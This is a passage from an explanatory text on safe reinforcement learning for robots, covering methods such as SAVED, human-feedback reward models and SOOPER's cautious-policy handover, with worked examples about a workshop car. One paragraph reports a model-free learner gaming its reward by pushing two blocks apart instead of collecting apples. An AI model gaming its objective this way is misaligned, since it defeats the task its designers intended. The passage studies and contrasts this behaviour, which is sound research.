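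Abbeel and Ng argue from experience that policies for performing a task tend to be gentler than policies for exploring. None of the dozens of task policies they had flown on their autonomous helicopter ever deliberately jerked it back and forth. Their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the limits of flight by moving the control sticks through their extreme positions. The strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air. Demonstrations are also risky if the teacher has to push the machine to the limit of what it can survive.

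### Staying close to past successes

A learner can also use demonstrations to limit where its plans may end. *Extending Deep Model Predictive Control with Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called SAVED. SAVED collects every state from every successful run, starting with the demonstrations, and treats any state within a distance $\alpha$ of one of these as familiar. An ensemble of five networks learns the dynamics.

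The computer simulates each candidate plan several times and rejects it if any simulated trajectory ends outside the familiar region or if more than a fraction $1-\beta$ of the trajectories break a safety limit. With $\beta=0.8$ and 20 simulations, a plan may break the limits in up to four of them. As with SafeMPC, the machine can leave the familiar region partway through a plan, and each new success enlarges that region. A learned value function estimates how much longer the task will take after the plan ends, so short plans are enough.

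The researchers tested SAVED on a da Vinci surgical robot, whose cable-driven arms are delicate and imprecise. The robot had to speed up demonstrated movements while staying inside a 1 cm tube around them. A run counted as a success only if the arm reached the goal without leaving the tube.

| Task | Successful runs during training | Steps in demonstrations | Steps after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
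| Part of a figure of eight | over 80% | 40 | 26 |
| Wrapping thread for a surgical knot | over 75% | 34 | 22 |

Thananjeyan and colleagues describe violations as occasional, and the success rates imply that fewer than 20% of the runs on the first task and fewer than 25% on the second broke the limit. Fifty training runs took about an hour. Afterwards the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials, so at 95% confidence its failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

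A comparison planner used the same kind of ensemble and the same violation check, but it had neither the familiar region nor the value function and needed longer plans. On the figure of eight, it almost always left the tube. The researchers suspect that its search rarely found a long plan that met the limits. On the knot, it rarely broke the limits but almost never finished. SAVED had no violations in four simulated navigation tasks.

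A machine can be close to a state from a past success and still be unable to succeed. Suppose a teacher drove the workshop car at 2.5 m/s at a point 2 m from the block. With brakes that slow it by 2 m/s each second, the car could stop in 1.56 m. At 3 m/s it would need 2.25 m and would hit the block. If the computer uses Euclidean distance, with position in metres and speed in metres per second, the two states are 0.5 apart, so an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would make both familiar. The theory behind SAVED avoids this problem by assuming that the dynamics are known and that the machine can always stay within the set of states from past successes, but on the surgical robot the dynamics had to be learned.

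### Asking people about imagined trajectories

A person can recognise danger in a video without anyone having to cause it. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used this to train an agent in a simulated arena that stood in for the real world. The agent saw the arena through a camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

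Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere without falling. Their 15,000 trajectories, about 46 hours of movement, were used to train a model that predicts the next images. One contractor then watched clips of trajectories generated by this model and drew a curve under each one, high when the agent approached an apple and at the minimum when it came too close to the edge. These curves were used to train a second network to predict rewards.

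The first 500 clips showed random actions. For the next 200, the computer searched for trajectories that the reward network rated especially high or low. This revealed mistakes in the network that a planner would have exploited, and the contractor could correct them before the agent acted on them. The drawing took 10 hours in total.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A model-free learner ate all three but fell at least 900 times while learning. The new method had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, counting the contractors' falls. All of its training falls were human mistakes, which Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent.

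In another version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the reward signal. The model-free learner pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high without collecting any apples. The agent trained on human judgements collected apples there too, because the contractor marked contact with the blocks as bad.

The method reduces danger but not the amount of data needed. PILCO balanced its pole after 17.5 seconds of experience, whereas this method used 46 hours. Twenty people could share the work because anyone can steer around an arena, but Rahtz and colleagues point out that few people can fly a helicopter safely. Planning was also so slow that a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines simulating trajectories in parallel.

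A more serious gap is that the researchers could not test the finished agent inside the learned model before using it. In principle, engineers could do this and put the agent into operation only if it behaved well, but the model's images did not stay coherent for a whole episode. The researchers also chose the reward network's settings by trying out agents in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible with a real machine.

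### Handing over before the budget runs out

SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, starts from a cautious policy, which engineers can train in a simulator or from recorded data. The learner chooses the actions as long as the cautious policy could still take over and finish within the budget.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the cautious policy and $c_{<t}$ the discounted cost that the machine has actually incurred so far in the episode. Before each action, the computer calculates

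$$\Phi_t=c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

$Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action $a_t$ once and following $\hat\pi$ from then on. The computer rolls out this course under the average model and adds a surcharge at every step:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty after $n$ episodes, and $\lambda$ is a weight. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

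Suppose the budget is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\lambda$ is 10. The workshop car has brushed the block and accumulated a cost of 0.3 after 20 steps. The learner now proposes full throttle through a narrow gap. The average model predicts a cost of 0.4 for this action followed by cautious driving. The discounted uncertainties add up to 0.05, and multiplying them by $\lambda$ gives 0.5, so $Q$ is $0.4+0.5=0.9$. Since $0.99^{20}$ is about 0.82, $\Phi$ is about $0.3+0.82\times0.9=1.04$. This is over the budget, so the cautious policy takes over.

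| Situation | Cost so far | Predicted cost | Surcharge | $\Phi$ | Who chooses the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in learning | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.04 | Cautious policy |
| The same, without the earlier contact | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.74 | Learner |
| Later, with a better model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.79 | Learner |

The handover works because $Q$ already includes the cost of cautious driving after the proposed action. If the computer rejects the learner's next proposal, the cautious policy takes over from a state whose expected cost was part of the last check. If it rejects the first proposal of an episode, the cautious policy drives from the start, which the engineers have assumed is safe.

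### Ending imagined episodes at the handover

A safety filter can leave a learner proposing the same forbidden action forever. SOOPER prevents this by also applying the filter's test while the learner trains in the model. When $\Phi$ reaches the budget, the imagined episode ends and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would collect from there.

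Suppose the cautious policy earns a total reward of 6 from the starting line. A fast route earns 3 before it triggers the handover, and the cautious policy would earn another 4 from that point, so the route is worth 7. A slightly wider route earns 9 without triggering the handover. The learner therefore chooses the wider route, even though no actions were labelled as dangerous. If the model later becomes accurate enough for the fast route to pass the test, the learner can reconsider it.

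Thomas and colleagues also ended imagined episodes early, but with a penalty that engineers had to choose. In SOOPER, the cautious policy determines the final reward. The learner's problem no longer has a separate cost limit, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. The learner can crash any number of times in the model, because SOOPER repeats the test before every real action.

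The learner also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states:

$$\big(\gamma^t\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\sqrt{\gamma^t}\,\lambda_{\text{expand}}\big)\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

The weight on the second part shrinks more slowly over an episode. After 500 steps with $\gamma=0.99$, it is 0.081, compared with 0.007 for the first part. This part rewards collecting data that will make more policies pass the safety test, even where the task offers little reward. ActSafe collects such data in a separate stage before it pursues the task, whereas SOOPER collects it while improving at the task.

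### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. Most of their assumptions resemble ActSafe's: Gaussian noise, a calibrated model, and known limits on the complexity of the dynamics and on how fast the dynamics, rewards, costs and model uncertainty can change. They assume a cautious policy instead of an initial safe set. This policy meets the budget under every dynamics function the prior knowledge allows, and its cost from every state is no higher than the best safe policy's.

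A second theorem bounds the *regret*, the total reward the learner misses by not using the best safe policy from the start. Over $N$ episodes, the regret grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much information the data can provide. Quadrupling the number of episodes would halve the bound on average regret per episode if $\Gamma$ stayed constant, but $\Gamma$ grows with the data, and each doubling of $\Gamma$ raises the bound about elevenfold. Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, which covers only the final policy, this one covers rewards during learning.

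The weight in the safety proof is far larger than the 10 in the example. It is

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\bar C$ the larger of the highest one-step cost and a constant of the similarity function. For five state variables, $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta_N=7.9$ and noise of 0.01, $\lambda$ is about 250,000. The uncertainties along the whole predicted path would then have to add up to less than 0.000004 to stay within a budget of 1. If they referred to positions in metres, that would be four thousandths of a millimetre. A car with this weight would leave almost all the driving to the cautious policy for a very long time.

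Discounting also weakens the guarantee for long drives. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 meets the budget, because the discounted cost is 0.0066. Preventing late crashes requires a discount factor closer to 1, which raises $\lambda$ further.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The practical version replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and trains the policy on short rollouts, much as MBPO does. Wendl and colleagues compared it with three other methods on five simulated tasks. All methods started from the same cautious policy, trained under deliberately wrong dynamics. Of the three, SAILR also hands over to a backup policy, and the other two are standard methods for problems with cost limits.

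Over five random seeds, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on every task. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of any other method that stayed within the budget. The researchers estimated costs by averaging batches of 128 trajectories, so individual episodes may still have exceeded it.

SOOPER also stayed within its limits on a cart-pole task with camera images as input, and came close to the best possible reward. In another test, the cautious policy was trained entirely on two million recorded transitions, with a penalty for uncertain predictions. SOOPER improved on that policy and beat the other methods while staying within the limit. At ten transitions a second, the workshop car would need 56 hours to record that much data.

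The hardware trial used a remote-controlled race car and a task much like SBSRL's, with three tyres in front of the goal. The car started from a policy trained in a simulator that calculates the car's motion from physical laws, whereas SBSRL's car started from recorded driving. Over five learning runs, the final policy earned about twice the cautious policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. These runs show that a policy from an imperfect simulator can protect a fast car while it learns, but five are too few to show that failures are rare.

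In future work, Wendl and colleagues would like to limit the probability of entering particular states, rather than the average cost, and to let a machine learn in one continuous run without resets.

### World models pretrained on other robots

A robot can also start with a model that has learned from other robots. This is now common for robots that handle objects, and it can be indispensable. *SWAM* (2026) pretrained versions of its model on roughly 22,500 to 90,000 hours of video, then tested them on real robots that stacked cups, folded towels and put gifts into boxes. Without pretraining, the success rate was 0% on every task.

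Some of these methods remove real practice altogether. *World-Gymnast* describes a robot policy that improved using only imagined trajectories, which started from an image of the real scene and a written instruction. Its success rate at closing a drawer rose from 62% to 100%. Failing to close a drawer does little harm, so the result is better evidence of skill than of safety.

Pretraining alone may not make a model accurate enough for a particular robot. *WorldSample* reports that its pretrained video model predicted poorly on the target robot until it received data from that robot. *RISE* (2026) first trained a dynamics model on large robot datasets for about seven days with 16 processors, then adapted it to each task for about three days with eight, using data that included successes and failures. *RISE* used the model only to train the policy, which saves time on the robot, but the model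 cannot stop a bad action when the policy runs on the robot.

*A Recipe for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Manipulation* (2025) uses a more cautious method. It trains a world model in simulation, then uses a small set of successful real demonstrations to adjust how the network encodes observations and chooses actions. The robot does not practise on its own during this stage, so adaptation is as safe as the demonstrations. But the real data contain no failures, so the model can learn what happens after a mistake only from the simulator.

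SOOPER's theorem requires a limit on the prediction error for every state and action, and none of the success rates in these projects establishes one.

### If the simulator is wrong by more than expected

Wendl and colleagues describe a simulator by its predictions $\mu_0$ and a bound $u$ on its error. The true dynamics $f$ must satisfy

$$|f(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)|\le u(s,a)\quad\text{for every state and action}.$$

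The main objection to starting from a simulator is that somebody has to supply $u$. Suppose the simulator predicts that the workshop car's brakes slow it by 5 m/s each second, and the engineers set $u$ to 1. The worst plausible value is then 4, so a cautious policy may let the car approach the block at 2.8 m/s and start braking 1 m away. On a dusty part of the floor where the true value is 3, the car would hit the block at 1.4 m/s. SOOPER could not prevent this by handing control to the cautious policy, because that policy is itself unsafe there.

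More data may not correct the error. The plausible models after each episode must lie within all earlier bounds, so if the first bound excludes the true dynamics, all later sets of models exclude them too. Measurements on the dusty floor could reveal the error, because no model would fit both the new data and the old bound. But the car would have to brake on the dust to collect those measurements, and data from clean parts of the floor would not reveal the error beforehand.

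With a larger bound, the car must approach more slowly. If $u=3$, the worst deceleration is 2 m/s², so the car may approach at no more than 2 m/s. Since $u$ can differ between states and actions, engineers can keep it small for slow driving, which they have tested, and large for speeds at which the car might skid.

Engineers can measure the gap between the simulator and the real system at several points, but the largest gap they find is not a reliable bound on the gap elsewhere, especially when a planner exploits the simulator's errors.

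Wendl and colleagues answer the objection partly with their experiments. The learner kept to its budget, even on the real car, although its cautious policies came from simulators with the wrong dynamics. They also found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable in practice and note that engineers can recalibrate a model after training. The experiments are good evidence for the mismatches they included, but they don't help an engineer choose $u$ for a different floor, and recalibration works only where there are measurements.

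Part of the method needs no bound, because the sum $c_{<t}$ contains real costs. A car that keeps scraping the block therefore loses its freedom to explore, even if its model predicts no contact. This helps when harm builds up gradually, but not when the first collision destroys the car.

### If the data contain no accidents

Careful operators avoid danger, so their recordings may show little of it. On the server floor described earlier, the model learned less from a week of ordinary operation than from three hours of deliberate variation.

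Rahtz and colleagues tested this objection. They removed every trajectory with an unsafe event from the contractors' data, retrained the image model, collected new human judgements and retrained the reward network. The agent's safety did not change significantly. The contractor had marked states close to the edge as bad, so the agent turned away before the image model had to predict a fall.

This answer depends on a visible warning before the accident. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a very small change can turn a safe grip into a broken cup. They suggest that a model might learn about dropping from plastic cups, or that the robot might stay close enough to successful examples that it doesn't need to learn about dropping. They expect the second suggestion to fail when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as the red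 blocks did.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) presents LS3, a successor to SAVED for robots that see through a camera. Distances between images are a poor measure of how similar two situations are, so LS3 trains a classifier to recognise states from which the robot has succeeded before. Its initial data must include examples of the robot violating safety limits, which can come from earlier policies or from trials under human supervision.

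Both approaches are useful for the workshop car. A person watching an imagined drive can see that the car is about to hit the block, so the recordings need not contain a collision. But they cannot see that a turn at 3 m/s exceeds the tyres' grip, especially if the model shows the car completing it smoothly. Someone has to make the car skid at that speed, preferably in an open part of the workshop, before the model can predict the limit or the person judging it can know where it is.
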